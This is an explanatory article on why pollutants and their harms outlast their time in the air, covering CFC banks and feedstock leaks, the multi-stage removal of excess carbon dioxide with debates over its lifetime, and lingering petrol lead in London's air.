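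A change in the winds could explain the rise in estimated CFC-11 emissions, since slower transport into the upper stratosphere would temporarily reduce the loss of the gas, but regional measurements made that an unlikely explanation for most of the rise. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements to trace increased emissions to eastern China. According to NOAA's 2022 assessment, investigators located the source region for at least half of the unexpected emissions, and large reductions followed. Some CFC-12 may have come from the same unreported production. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Says Ozone Layer Slowly Healing, Hole to Mend by 2066* reports that CFC-11 emissions have returned to the level scientists expect, but NOAA considers the uncertainties too large to tell whether all the unexpected emissions have stopped.

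It is harder to establish how much CFC-11 the rogue factories made, because much of it probably went into foam. Lickley and colleagues assumed that 21% of the new production escaped in the year of manufacture. If so, emissions of 13,000 tonnes a year imply production of about 61,000 tonnes, most of it now inside products. They estimate that the episode left about 140,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 that could still leak out. If more of the gas escaped immediately, the factories made less, perhaps much less. Older products may also have contributed to the rise if people scrapped them faster than expected, but researchers still disagree about how much.

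### Gas that has not reached the air yet

The claim that residence time determines how fast harm reverses assumes that emissions stop. CFC emissions continued after production ended because foam panels, refrigerators and air-conditioning systems still held a large bank of gas that had been manufactured but not yet released.

In the early decades the bank was small relative to production. Most CFCs in the 1970s went into spray cans, solvents and open foams, and reached the air almost immediately. Countries phased out those uses, but manufacturers kept using CFCs in refrigeration, air conditioning and insulation, which are designed to hold the gas in. Lickley and colleagues estimate that up to 90% of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 produced in the 1990s went into banks.

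Let B be the amount in the bank and C the amount in the air, and suppose that the bank loses a fraction f of its contents each year. Then

dB/dt = −fB

dC/dt = fB − C/τ.

The bank empties exponentially. The air gains whatever the bank loses, and the stratosphere removes a fraction 1/τ of what is in the air. If the bank starts at B0 and the air at C0, the solution is

C(t) = C0 · exp(−t/τ) + f · B0 · [exp(−t/τ) − exp(−ft)] / (f − 1/τ).

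The first term is the decay of gas already in the air. The second is gas that has escaped from the bank and not yet broken down.

For example, if the bank starts half as large as the amount in the air, with f = 3% a year and a lifetime of 52 years, then after 50 years the first term is 0.38 of C0 and the second is 0.22. The total amount in the air is then 60% of what it was at the start.

| Years after production ends | In the air, no bank | In the air, with the bank | Still in the bank |
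|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 83% | 94% | 37% |
| 25 | 62% | 82% | 24% |
| 50 | 38% | 60% | 11% |
| 100 | 15% | 28% | 2% |

(All percentages are of the amount in the air when production ended.)

The difference is most striking at the beginning. In the first year, the amount in the air falls by 1.9% without a bank but only about 0.4% with one, because the bank replaces nearly four fifths of the loss. Someone who fitted an exponential curve to the first ten years of measurements would conclude that the gas had a lifetime of well over a century. With a bank, the amount in the air takes 81 years to fall to 38% of its starting level, instead of 50 years.

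The release rate has little effect on the amount in the air after 50 years. With f = 20% the figure is 59%, and if the entire bank escaped on the first day it would be 57%. A fast leak puts more gas into the air, but earlier, so the stratosphere has longer to destroy it. Only a very slow leak makes much difference. With f = 1% the figure is 50%, though most of the bank's gas has yet to escape. The release rate matters much more to anyone who wants to collect the gas. After 20 years, a bank that leaks 3% a year still has 55% of its contents, while one that leaks 20% a year has about 2%.

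### Estimating the size of the banks

Nobody has a complete list of the world's old foam, so researchers have to infer how much gas it contains. Until 2006, the international ozone assessments estimated the bank, the gas produced but not yet released, by taking all reported production and subtracting all emissions since production began. The emissions were calculated from measurements of the air.

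Subtracting one large, uncertain number from another gives a very unreliable answer. If industry reported making 10 million tonnes of a gas and 9 million had escaped, the bank would be 1 million tonnes. If true production was 5% higher, the bank would be 1.5 million tonnes, or 50% larger. Lickley and colleagues similarly found that raising reported production of CFC-11 by 5% increased the calculated bank in 2011 by about 50%, and raising it by 10% doubled the bank.

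The assumed lifetime affects the estimate just as much. If the lifetime is shorter, the stratosphere has destroyed more gas, so past emissions must have been larger to explain the present concentration, and less can be left in the bank. With the 45-year lifetime from the 2003 assessment, the calculated CFC-11 bank is empty by 2010, whereas the longer, changing lifetimes from the models give about 1 million tonnes for that year.

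The alternative is to build an inventory by estimating how much gas went into each kind of product and how quickly each kind leaks. Lickley and colleagues took their leak rates from an inventory that Paul Ashford and colleagues published in 2004. In that inventory, half the CFC-11 in spray cans and solvents escapes in the year of production and the other half in the next. Closed-cell foam, a rigid insulation that holds the gas in sealed bubbles, loses 3.66% of its gas a year, a half-life of about 19 years. This foam holds most of the remaining CFC-11, while nearly all the CFC still in cooling systems is CFC-12. Inventories gave much larger banks than the subtraction method, and for years it was unclear which was right.

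Lickley and colleagues combined the two methods. For each year from 1955 to 2016, their model calculated the bank as the previous year's bank minus leaks, plus the part of new production that did not escape immediately. They gave production and the leak rates ranges of plausible values, drawing the leak rates from the inventory and assuming that true production was at least 95% of the reported figure and could be considerably higher. They then simulated a million possible histories and compared each history's yearly emissions with the emissions calculated from measured concentrations since 1980. They weighted each history by how well it matched, and the weighted histories gave a range for the bank. This is Bayesian inference, in which data update a prior range of estimates.

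Judging by the surviving histories, total CFC-11 production between 1955 and 2016 was probably about 13% higher than the values in earlier assessments, give or take 3%. The industry database left out the Soviet Union, which added as much as 20% in some early years, and by 2000 it was also missing significant production in large developing countries. The earlier assessments found so little in the banks because they missed this production and used lifetimes that were too short.

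The resulting banks were somewhat larger than even those in the product inventories. The 2018 assessment had concluded that the CFC-12 bank was already empty. Lickley and colleagues found that a substantial amount probably remained, but they warn that this depends on the lifetime of CFC-12. In their projections, the banks would release about 1.3 million tonnes of CFC-11 and 0.3 million tonnes of CFC-12 between 2020 and 2100. For CFC-11, that is about a quarter of the amount in the air in 2020. The illustration assumed a bank half as large as the airborne amount, so it overstates the delay from 2020 onwards. With a bank a quarter as large, about 49% would remain in the air after 50 years instead of 60%.

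These results depend on the ranges assumed for the inputs. Lickley and colleagues tested higher leak rates and higher production and found that the banks were moderately sensitive to both. Their projections also use gas lifetimes from models, and a shorter lifetime would mean a smaller bank. They argue that their estimates are more likely to be too low than too high, since production is unlikely to have been lower than reported and leak rates cannot be much lower than they assumed. This argument seems reasonable for production but is less reassuring about leak rates, which could have risen as buildings and refrigerators reached the end of their lives.

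### What destroying the banks would achieve

To estimate how much the banks affect the ozone layer, Lickley and colleagues projected chlorine levels over Antarctica under three scenarios. If the banks keep leaking, chlorine returns to its 1980 level in 2080. Destroying every bank in 2020 would have brought that date forward to 2074, and destroying them in 2000 would have brought it forward to 2067. Leaving the banks alone after 2020 therefore delays the return by about six years, and not destroying them between 2000 and 2020 had already delayed it by another seven.

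CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and their effect on the climate may be the stronger reason to collect them. The leaks between 2020 and 2100 would warm the climate as much over a century as about 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Roughly two thirds of this comes from CFC-11 and most of the rest from CFC-12. For comparison, Lickley and colleagues put the European Union's planned emission cuts from 2019 to 2030 at about 7 billion tonnes in total. Destroying the banks in 2000 would have avoided a further 25 billion tonnes.

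Delay has a similar effect in the two-reservoir model. In the illustrative case, destroying the whole bank on the day production ends leaves 38% of the gas in the air after 50 years, and never destroying it leaves 60%. Destroying it 20 years late leaves 49%, so the delay loses about half of the benefit. In those 20 years, 45% of the bank escapes, and no known method can collect it from the open air at a useful scale.

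Lickley and colleagues acknowledge that complete destruction is unrealistic. A technician can pump CFC-12 out of an old cooling system fairly easily. CFC-11 is much harder to recover because it is spread thinly through foam in walls, roofs and refrigerator casings, and shredding the foam releases some of it. Burying the foam carefully in a landfill may be better than shredding it, because soil microbes can break down some of the gas as it seeps out. Tearing out insulation that still works could be counterproductive if the building then needs more energy for heating. The obvious products to target are those that people are throwing away anyway.

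The Montreal Protocol does not prohibit emissions from banks, so collection depends on national rules and money. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, reports in its briefing *Kigali Amendment* (2026) that the treaty's fund is helping 127 developing countries to draw up inventories of unwanted gases and plans for collecting and disposing of them. The Secretariat also reports that the treaty's members approved another method of destruction, the steam plasma arc, at their meeting in November 2026. The approval covers only concentrated sources of CFCs and similar gases, so for most of the CFC-11 bank, somebody would first have to get the gas out of the foam. Inventories and approved equipment are useful, but someone still has to collect the gas, and the banks shrink by a few per cent a year in the meantime.

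### Leaks from chemical plants

Ozone-depleting gases still reach the air from chemical plants as well as from banks. Companies may legally go on making these gases as feedstocks, which are raw materials for other chemicals. Some of the feedstock escapes, although in principle the plant converts all of it into something else.

A bank holds a finite amount of gas and can only run down, so its gas eventually disappears from the air. A feedstock leak keeps adding gas for as long as the factories operate, and adds more if they expand, so some remains in the air indefinitely.

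When countries exempted feedstocks in the 1990s, the treaty's technical advisers expected their use to decline and estimated that well-run plants lost about 0.5% of production. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that feedstock use instead grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that typical losses are 3.6% of production: 2.5% during manufacture, 0.5% during distribution and 0.6% during conversion into the final product.

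As with CFC-11, air measurements revealed the problem. The clearest case is carbon tetrachloride, once a raw material for CFCs. After countries ended its other uses in 2010, emissions stayed at tens of thousands of tonnes a year. That was more than losses of 0.5%, by-product emissions from making PVC plastic and seepage from old landfills could explain together. Researchers eventually raised the estimated loss rate to 4.3%.

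A similar discrepancy had appeared for CFC-113, a former solvent that left almost no bank. Lickley and colleagues calculated emissions of about 7,300 tonnes a year for 2005 to 2015 (uncertainty range 3,700 to 10,100). Factories made about 131,000 tonnes as a feedstock in 2014, so a 0.5% loss would have been only about 700 tonnes. A 3.6% loss would be about 4,700 tonnes, which is within the range. The higher leak rate could therefore explain most of the emissions without any secret production.

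Reimann and colleagues projected the chlorine over the mid-latitudes to 2100 for three different leak rates, starting from total emissions in 2024 equivalent to about 90,000 tonnes of CFC-11. (The equivalent counts each gas by how much ozone it destroys per tonne.)

| Feedstock losses from 2024 | Total emissions in 2050, as CFC-11 | Return to the 1980 level |
|---|---|---|
| Current rates, mostly 3.6% | 63,000 tonnes | 2073 |
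| 0.5% | 30,000 tonnes | 2066 |
| None | 15,000 tonnes | 2065 |

Current leak rates delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years (range 6 to 11). Reducing them to 0.5% would help nearly as much as eliminating them. NOAA's 2022 assessment had put the gain from eliminating feedstock emissions at almost four years, so the estimate has roughly doubled. The seven years can't be directly compared with, or added to, the six that Lickley and colleagues attribute to the banks, because the first figure is for the mid-latitudes and the second is for Antarctica.

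The projection depends on assumptions about the chemical industry. Reimann and colleagues assume that production of carbon tetrachloride grows by 4% a year until 2034 and then levels off. They assume that production of HCFC-142b, which is used to make a plastic for electric-car batteries, grows by 6% a year until 2034 and then by 4% a year until 2050. Slower growth would shorten the delay. But they also assume losses of 3.6% for one of the halons, and another estimate of 26% would add the equivalent of 11,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to emissions in 2050.

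Much of the demand for carbon tetrachloride comes from the effort to replace other harmful gases. Manufacturers use it to make hydrofluoroolefins, short-lived refrigerants that are replacing hydrofluorocarbons. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and HCFCs, do little harm to ozone but strongly warm the climate. Better seals and capture equipment at a limited number of plants could cut these losses, so they are easier to control than leaks from foam in millions of buildings. In November 2025, however, the treaty's members postponed a decision on feedstocks, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

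## Carbon dioxide: why no single lifetime describes it

A single lifetime is a fair approximation for a CFC, which is destroyed in the stratosphere, but nothing in the air destroys carbon dioxide. Plants, soils and seawater absorb it, then release much of it again. An excess shrinks quickly at first, then more and more slowly as the faster removal processes reach their limits. A single lifetime would require the same fraction of the remaining excess to be removed each year, so it doesn't describe carbon dioxide.

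### One molecule and the excess

Mackie (2010), in *A residential lifetime*, uses round numbers to estimate the residence time of a carbon dioxide molecule. The air holds about 750 billion tonnes of carbon as carbon dioxide, and plants and the sea take up about 200 billion tonnes of it each year. Dividing the first by the second gives a little under four years.

Land and sea return almost as much carbon to the air each year as they take from it. Plants take in carbon dioxide as they grow, and plants and soil microbes release it again. Carbon dioxide also constantly crosses the sea surface in both directions. If a molecule from a car exhaust dissolves in the sea and another molecule leaves the sea in its place, the first molecule's stay in the air is over, but the amount of carbon dioxide in the air has not changed.

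The adjustment time of an excess depends only on the net flow out of the air, which is a small difference between two very large flows. In *Atmospheric Lifetime of Fossil Fuel Carbon Dioxide*, Archer, Eby and colleagues (2009) attribute much of the public confusion about carbon dioxide to mixing up this time with the time a single molecule stays in the air. The IPCC contributed to the confusion with a table in its 1990 summary for policymakers, which gave carbon dioxide a lifetime of 50 to 200 years. That was the time an excess takes to come into balance with the ocean, and a good part of the excess is still in the air at that point. The 1995 and 2001 reports lowered the bottom of the range to five years, presumably because individual molecules leave the air that quickly. The 2007 summary dropped the table.

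### What bomb radiocarbon measures

Nuclear tests in the 1950s and early 1960s roughly doubled the amount of radiocarbon, a radioactive form of carbon, in the air. After most open-air testing stopped in 1963, about half of the extra radiocarbon left the air in little more than a decade. Radioactive decay caused almost none of this drop, because radiocarbon has a half-life of about 5,700 years. If extra carbon dioxide behaved the same way, most of it would be gone from the air within a few decades.

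The decline of radiocarbon in the air doesn't show how quickly excess carbon dioxide declines, because radiocarbon labels only a tiny fraction of the molecules, and swapping molecules between reservoirs is enough to remove the label from the air. Before industrialisation, the air held about 589 billion tonnes of carbon and the top 100 metres of the ocean held about 900 billion, according to *Lifetime of Excess Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* (Schwartz, 2021). If these were the only two reservoirs, labelled molecules added to the air would spread until they made up the same fraction of the carbon in each. About 40% of them (589 divided by 1,489) would then be in the air.

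Extra carbon dioxide divides very differently because of the chemistry of seawater. Köhler, Hauck and colleagues (2017), in *Comment on "Scrutinizing the carbon cycle and CO2 residence time"*, explain that about 90% of the inorganic carbon in the sea is bicarbonate, 9% is carbonate and only 1% is dissolved carbon dioxide, the one form that can pass back into the air. Most of the carbon dioxide that enters the water reacts with carbonate:

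CO2 + CO3²⁻ + H2O → 2 HCO3⁻

Carbon dioxide that dissolves in seawater reacts with carbonate, which is scarce. As the carbonate is used up, more of the incoming gas stays as dissolved carbon dioxide, and the flow back to the air rises. The Revelle factor, which measures this effect, is the percentage rise in dissolved carbon dioxide divided by the percentage rise in total inorganic carbon. It lies between 8 and 15 in the open ocean.

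With a Revelle factor of 10, a 10% rise in the air's carbon dioxide is in balance with a rise of only 1% in the surface ocean's carbon. In the two-reservoir example, these rises are 59 billion tonnes in the air and 9 billion in the water, so 87% of the excess stays in the air and the surface ocean takes up only 13%, compared with 60% of a label.

The fall of bomb radiocarbon does not measure the four-year residence time either. It was slower, because plants and the surface ocean returned some of the labelled molecules to the air. Researchers also usually report radiocarbon as a ratio to ordinary carbon, and burning fossil fuels, which contain no radiocarbon, made that ratio fall faster.

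### The order of removal

Excess carbon dioxide leaves the air by four main routes. They all start at once, but the slow ones matter only after the fast ones have nearly finished.

| Process | Timescale | Share of a release removed |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake by plants, soils and the surface ocean | Years to decades | About half within 30 years, including some early mixing into deeper water |
| Mixing into the deep ocean | 200 to 2,000 years | A further 15 to 30%, leaving 20 to 35% |
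| Reaction with carbonate sediments and rocks | 3,000 to 17,000 years | 3 to 18% |
| Weathering of silicate rocks | 80,000 to 160,000 years | 4 to 15% |

The first two rows combine figures that Archer and colleagues report. The last two draw mainly on *Assessing the lifetime of anthropogenic CO2 and its sensitivity* (Kaufhold, Willeit and colleagues, 2025). Because the rows come from different sources, the shares need not add up to exactly 100%. Kaufhold and colleagues simulated the next 100,000 years for total emissions of up to 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly the amount in all conventional fossil fuels, and fitted a sum of exponential curves to the decline in atmospheric CO2.

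Extra carbon dioxide makes plants grow faster, and some of the carbon ends up in wood and soil. By the time carbon dioxide peaked in these simulations, the land had taken up 19 to 39% of the emissions and the ocean 15 to 22%. Both shares were smaller when emissions were larger. Warming reduces the uptake on land because soil microbes release carbon faster in warm soil. In the highest-emission scenarios, soils had lost up to 150 billion tonnes of carbon after 1,000 years, but vegetation had gained more than the soils lost.

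The surface ocean can absorb much more carbon dioxide only as currents carry its carbon down and bring up water that has not absorbed any of the excess. In the fitted curves, this process has a lifetime of 390 to 810 years. The currents are also sensitive to warming. With the largest release, the Atlantic overturning current weakened for centuries and carbon built up near the surface.

The carbon dioxide has by then made the deep ocean more acidic, and the water begins to dissolve calcium carbonate, mostly the remains of shells, on the sea floor:

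CO2 + CaCO3 + H2O → 2 HCO3⁻

The reaction neutralises the acid, so the sea can take up more carbon dioxide from the air. Rainwater dissolves limestone on land with the same effect. The supply of carbonate on the sea floor is limited, because the clay mixed in with it stays behind as the carbonate dissolves and eventually covers what is left. Archer and colleagues estimate that a release of 5,000 billion tonnes would nearly use up the available carbonate.

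Even then, all the carbon is still in the air, the sea or living things and soils. Only the weathering of silicate rocks, such as basalt and granite, turns the excess back into rock:

CO2 + CaSiO3 → CaCO3 + SiO2

Kaufhold and colleagues estimate the lifetime for this last stage at 107,000 to 159,000 years using the fitted curves, and at 80,000 to 105,000 years using a second method that calculates the rate of decline at each moment. Several earlier studies found much longer lifetimes. Weathering is faster in the newer model, partly because the model calculates it region by region and weathering is concentrated in warm, wet places.

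When the removal of carbon dioxide from the air is divided into stages, the silicate weathering stage removes only 4 to 15% of a release. But after 100,000 years, weathering has removed 62 to 78% of all the emitted carbon, because it also removes carbon that the ocean took up earlier and returns to the air as the amount there falls.

In these simulations, 75% of the emissions took between 197 and 1,820 years after the peak to leave the air. About 10% was still there after 10,000 years and 4.3% after 100,000.

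### Larger releases leave a larger share

If a gas is removed at a rate proportional to its amount, the share left after a given time is the same whether the release is a tonne or a billion tonnes. To test how far carbon dioxide departs from this pattern, Archer and colleagues ran nine carbon-cycle models with sudden releases of 1,000 and 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon. By comparison, people had emitted about 518 billion tonnes by 2010, including the carbon from clearing land. The first runs included only uptake by the ocean. Where a model allowed it, the researchers then added the effects of warming, sediments, weathering and vegetation one at a time.

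| Release | Time to come into balance with the ocean | Share then left in the air |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 billion tonnes | About 250 years, give or take 90 | About 20% |
| 5,000 billion tonnes | About 450 years, give or take 200 | About 35% |

The times are lifetimes of fitted exponential curves, so reaching a balance between air and ocean takes several times as long, up to about 20 centuries. Reactions with carbonate then reduced the remainder with a lifetime of 3,000 to 7,000 years. The models disagreed considerably about the later stages, and the runs stopped at 10,000 years, before these reactions were complete. The share left after the ocean stage is more certain because it depends mainly on the size of the ocean and the chemistry of seawater. The models also came reasonably close to the ocean's measured uptake in the 1990s, except for one that treated the ocean as a single well-mixed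 body of water.

A larger release leaves a larger share of its carbon dioxide in the air because it uses up more of the ocean's carbonate and warms the water, which then holds less gas. So far the effect is modest. Schwartz (2024), in *Three-Compartment, Two Parameter, Concentration-Driven Model for Uptake of Excess Atmospheric CO2*, calculates that the ocean now takes up about 1% of the excess in the air each year, and that this fraction has fallen by about 17% over the industrial era. He attributes the fall to the carbonate chemistry and to a growing return flow from the deep ocean. Uptake by the land is harder to predict. It roughly equals the ocean's today, but Archer and colleagues warn that it could level off within decades, or that the land could even become a source.

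Each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted causes roughly the same warming even as the share that stays in the air grows. This is because carbon dioxide already absorbs most of the radiation at the wavelengths it absorbs best, so each tonne added to the air has a weaker effect. The forcing rises with the logarithm of the concentration, so it also fades more slowly than the excess carbon dioxide. If the concentration fell from twice the pre-industrial level to one and a half times, half of the excess would be gone, but 58% of the forcing (ln 1.5 divided by ln 2) would remain. Temperature and sea level lag even further behind the fall in concentration.

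### A sum of exponentials

For releases that are small compared with what is already in the air, one formula is a good enough summary of the first thousand years. Fortunat Joos and colleagues published it in 2013, after adding 100 billion tonnes of carbon to the present-day atmosphere in a range of carbon-cycle models and averaging the results. The fraction left after t years is

R(t) = 0.2173 + 0.2240 · exp(−t/394.4) + 0.2824 · exp(−t/36.54) + 0.2763 · exp(−t/4.304).

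The four weights add up to 1. The first term is constant because the carbonate and silicate stages are too slow to show up in a thousand years. The other three terms roughly separate fast uptake from slow, but they come from fitting a curve, so none corresponds exactly to one process.

After 100 years, the terms are 0.217, 0.174, 0.018 and nearly zero, so 41% of the emitted carbon dioxide is still in the air. After 1,000 years, the second term has shrunk to 0.018 and about 24% is left. Köhler and colleagues cite about 18% for 1,000 years from the same study, so the 1,000-year figure is less certain than the 100-year figure.

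| Years after the release | Still in the air | Single lifetime that would leave the same share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 26 years |
| 30 | 55% | 50 years |
| 100 | 41% | 112 years |
| 500 | 28% | 390 years |
| 1,000 | 24% | 690 years |

The last column shows that a single lifetime calculated for carbon dioxide grows with the length of time considered. Archer and colleagues compare carbon dioxide to radioactive waste, which is a mixture of substances with very different half-lives, so its total radioactivity follows no single exponential curve.

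The formula describes a fresh release. The excess in the air when emissions stop will shrink more slowly, because much of it has been there for decades and the fast processes have already removed their share. If emissions had grown by 2% a year for centuries and then stopped overnight, 68% of the excess would still be in the air 100 years later, compared with 41% for a single fresh release. The 68% comes from applying the formula to each year's emissions and adding up the results.

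### Why the average misleads

When the decline has a long tail, the mean lifetime of an excess tonne gives almost no indication of when most of the gas leaves. Archer (2005), in *Fate of fossil fuel CO2 in geologic time*, calculated a mean lifetime of 30,000 to 35,000 years for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels.

A simplified release shows where such a number comes from. Let 75% of the gas leave with a lifetime of 100 years, 15% with a lifetime of 5,000 years and 10% with a lifetime of 300,000 years. The mean is each share times its lifetime, added up:

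0.75 × 100 + 0.15 × 5,000 + 0.10 × 300,000 = 30,825 years.

Half of the gas is gone after about 110 years, but its mean lifetime is nearly 31,000 years, and 97% of that mean comes from the last tenth of the gas to be removed. If weathering turned out to be three times as fast, with a lifetime of 100,000 years, the mean would fall to about 11,000 years, but the decline over the first thousand years would be almost the same.

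A short average lifetime is just as misleading, because it reflects only the present rate of removal, which will fall. Dividing the excess carbon dioxide in the air by today's net uptake gives 50 to 100 years, depending on whether uptake on land is counted. The share left after a stated time, such as 100 or 1,000 years, is more useful.

### Schwartz's case for about a century

Stephen Schwartz of Brookhaven National Laboratory argues that attention to the long tail has obscured how soon most of the excess would disappear. In *Observation Based Budget and Lifetime of Excess Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* (Schwartz, 2021), he divides the world's carbon among five reservoirs: the air, the surface ocean, the deep ocean, and a fast and a slow part of the land's plants and soils. He derives the rate of mixing between the surface and deep ocean from measurements of how fast the ocean takes up heat.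 He leaves two settings for the land adjustable and keeps the combinations that reproduce the past record of carbon dioxide.

In Schwartz's model, 59% of the excess (range 51 to 67%) disappears within 100 years after emissions stop. Schwartz puts the adjustment time at 78 to 140 years, though 15 to 20% stays much longer. The 41% left after a century should be compared with the 68% left when emissions grow and then stop, not with the matching 41% that the formula of Joos and colleagues gives for a fresh release. By Schwartz's measure, other carbon-cycle models give lifetimes of 150 to 350 years over the first century, which would leave about half to three quarters of the excess at its end.

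David Archer reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended against publishing it, saying it would "just sow confusion". He objected that Schwartz had in effect assumed today's rate of decline would continue, even though seawater becomes less able to take up carbon dioxide as it absorbs more. He also said the paper had left out the long tail of the decline.

Schwartz answered that he had taken his definition from Archer and colleagues, who had described a lifetime as the time until the concentration "recovers substantially" towards its original level. He argued that losing 80 to 85% of the excess was surely substantial, whatever happened to the rest. He also said that his model includes the chemistry of seawater. That chemistry has already reduced the fraction of the excess that passes into the deep ocean each year by 30%, and the fraction would recover as carbon dioxide fell after emissions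 stopped. The nearly exponential curve came from the model's equations, and he had not imposed it.

Schwartz is right that the definition matters, since a mean of 30,000 years is little use to somebody who wants to know when most of the excess would be gone. But definitions can't explain why the excess falls so much faster in his model than in others by the same measure. Michael MacCracken, who commented on the paper, questioned two of its simplifications. The model treats the deep ocean as one well-mixed box, while in reality heat and carbon first build up in the upper several hundred metres. The land in the model also seems to keep all its extra carbon as the concentration in the air falls, when one would expect it to release some. Both would tend to make the concentration fall too quickly. The model's match with past measurements is only limited reassurance, because carbon dioxide was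 rising throughout that period, so the measurements could reveal little about how carbon flows back into the air. For now, the slower decline in the other models is better supported.

### The claim of four years

A more radical claim, made several times, is that excess carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere as fast as a single molecule does. Cawley, in *The Independence of Global Warming on Residence Time of CO2*, recalls publishing a rebuttal of one version in 2011 because the point had seemed so obvious that nobody had written a paper on it. Köhler and colleagues rebutted another version, by Hermann Harde, in 2017. The most detailed recent version is by Demetris Koutsoyiannis, a hydrologist at the National Technical University of Athens.

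In *The superiority of refined reservoir routing (RRR) in modelling atmospheric carbon dioxide*, Koutsoyiannis treats the air as one reservoir whose outflow is proportional to its contents. He finds a mean residence time of about four years and a response time no longer than that. He objects to the formula of Joos and colleagues because they fitted it to model output rather than measurements, and he rejects the idea that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels stays in the air longer than carbon dioxide from natural sources.

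A molecule of carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for about four years, whatever its origin. The longer times in IPCC reports describe how long the excess carbon dioxide lasts, whichever molecules make it up.

In reply to critics, Koutsoyiannis built a second model with separate reservoirs for air, land and ocean. In this model, about 90% of an added tonne leaves the air with a lifetime of 3.5 years, 8% leaves with a lifetime of nearly 70 years, and about 2% stays. This happens because the model treats the whole ocean as a single reservoir of about 38,700 billion tonnes of carbon, which returns carbon to the air in proportion to its total contents. Carbon that enters the water spreads through the full depth at once and hardly increases the return flow. The model has no surface layer and no Revelle factor. Köhler and colleagues had already made the same criticism of Harde, arguing that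 even the simplest model needs at least the air and the surface ocean, connected by the Revelle factor.

At steady state, the excess of a gas in the air equals its emission rate times its lifetime. People emit about 11 billion tonnes of carbon a year. If the excess had a lifetime of four years, those emissions could sustain only about 46 billion tonnes of it. The actual excess is around 270 billion tonnes, so most of it would have to come from a source other than human emissions.

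Koutsoyiannis accepts this and says the source is a biosphere that has expanded because of warming. In his calculation, annual natural emissions grew by 54 billion tonnes between 1958 and 2023, nearly five times present annual human emissions. He inferred that growth rather than measuring it. He assumed that natural uptake rises in proportion to the carbon dioxide in the air, with the four-year lifetime, and then calculated the natural emissions needed to balance the carbon budget. The growth therefore follows from the assumption he set out to defend. Natural emissions and natural uptake can also both increase without adding carbon to the air, as when plants grow and rot faster.

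The record of where the carbon went is stronger evidence. Of the 518 billion tonnes of carbon that people had emitted by 2010, Köhler and colleagues find about 238 billion in the air and 150 billion in the ocean. Researchers can trace the ocean share by several independent methods. The remaining 130 billion must have gone into plants and soils. Since the land and the ocean have both taken up carbon overall, neither can be the source of the increase in the air.

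## When the harm outlasts the pollutant in the air

The harm from lead, acid rain and carbon dioxide can last longer than the air takes to clear. Lead that settled on London decades ago still blows back into the air. Forest soils are very slow to regain the calcium that acid rain removed, and the ocean keeps absorbing heat long after carbon dioxide emissions stop.

### The slowest link

Suppose a pollutant has a lifetime of a years in the air, and the system it damages has a recovery time of b years. Each year the system closes a fraction 1/b of the gap between its present damage and the damage that the present amount of pollutant would sustain. If the two are in balance when emissions stop, the share of the damage left after t years is

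D(t) = [a · exp(−t/a) − b · exp(−t/b)] / (a − b).

Swapping a and b leaves the formula unchanged, so the lake recovers on the same schedule whether the longer time belongs to the lake or to the air. The term with the longer time decays more slowly, so it governs the late stage of recovery.

| Lifetime in the air | Recovery time of the system | Damage left after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
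|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 30 years | 72% | 19% | 4% |
| 52 years | 1 year | 84% | 39% | 15% |
| 52 years | 30 years | 97% | 65% | 30% |

In the first row, a lifetime of 100 days instead of 10 would give the same percentages.

The same reasoning applies to longer chains, such as from air to soil to stream to fish. But a slow link matters only in proportion to the share of the harm that passes through it. If 99% of a harm comes straight from the air and 1% comes through the soil, most people will stop noticing the harm once the air clears, though traces will remain until the soil clears too.

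### Petrol lead in London's air

Britain finished phasing out leaded petrol in 1999. Lead particles stay in the air for about a week, so the petrol lead should have been gone within a month or so. In 2021 Eléonore Resongles, Dominik Weiss and colleagues reported that lead from petrol still made up roughly 32 to 43% of the lead in London's airborne particles. They collected 18 samples at street level on Marylebone Road in summer 2018 and 20 on a 24-metre-high rooftop between 2014 and 2018, according to Imperial College London's *Lead from leaded petrol persists in London air despite ‘90s ban*.

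They identified the petrol lead by its isotopes, forms of an element that differ in atomic mass. The decay of uranium and thorium has added lead-206, lead-207 and lead-208 to the Earth's lead over time, so the proportions in an ore depend on its age and history. According to Chemistry World, the lead in British petrol came mainly from very old deposits in Australia and Canada and contained unusually little lead-206 relative to lead-207. *Pb isotopic composition of airborne particulate material*, a study of France and southern Britain, reports an average ratio of lead-206 to lead-207 of 1.067 for British petrol and a range of 1.143 to 1.155 for industrial lead.

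If the air contains a mixture of lead from two sources, its ratio falls between theirs. The share from petrol is approximately

f = (R_other − R_air) / (R_other − R_petrol),

where each R is a ratio of lead-206 to lead-207. Take a sample with a ratio of 1.12. If the other source has a ratio of 1.15, petrol supplied 0.030/0.083 of the lead, or 36%. If the other source is at 1.143 the answer is 30%, and at 1.155 it is 40%.

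Resongles and colleagues put uncertainties of 9 or 10 percentage points on their estimates, so the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half. London also has more than two sources of lead, including brakes, tyres and soil contaminated by old coal smoke, and a two-source calculation counts part of any lead with an intermediate isotope ratio as petrol lead. The estimate also depends on which isotopes are used. *The Historic Built Environment As a Long-Term Geochemical Archive* applies a petrol-and-coal model to the black crusts on old stone heads in Britain, and for one layer of crust, petrol's share of the lead is 7% with one pair of isotopes and 14% with another.

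Isotopes can't date the lead either, since petrol lead has the same ratio whether it left an exhaust pipe in 1965 or 1995. The evidence that the lead is old is that particles in the air closely match London's road dust and topsoil, and that leaded petrol is no longer sold. *Urban Airborne Lead* provides a different kind of evidence from El Paso, Texas, where researchers used X-rays to identify the lead compounds on 20 air filters from 1999 and 2005. Much of the lead was bound to humus, the decayed plant matter in soil, and exhaust and industry seem unlikely to have produced that compound directly. The paper concluded that contaminated local soil supplied most of the lead in the city's air.

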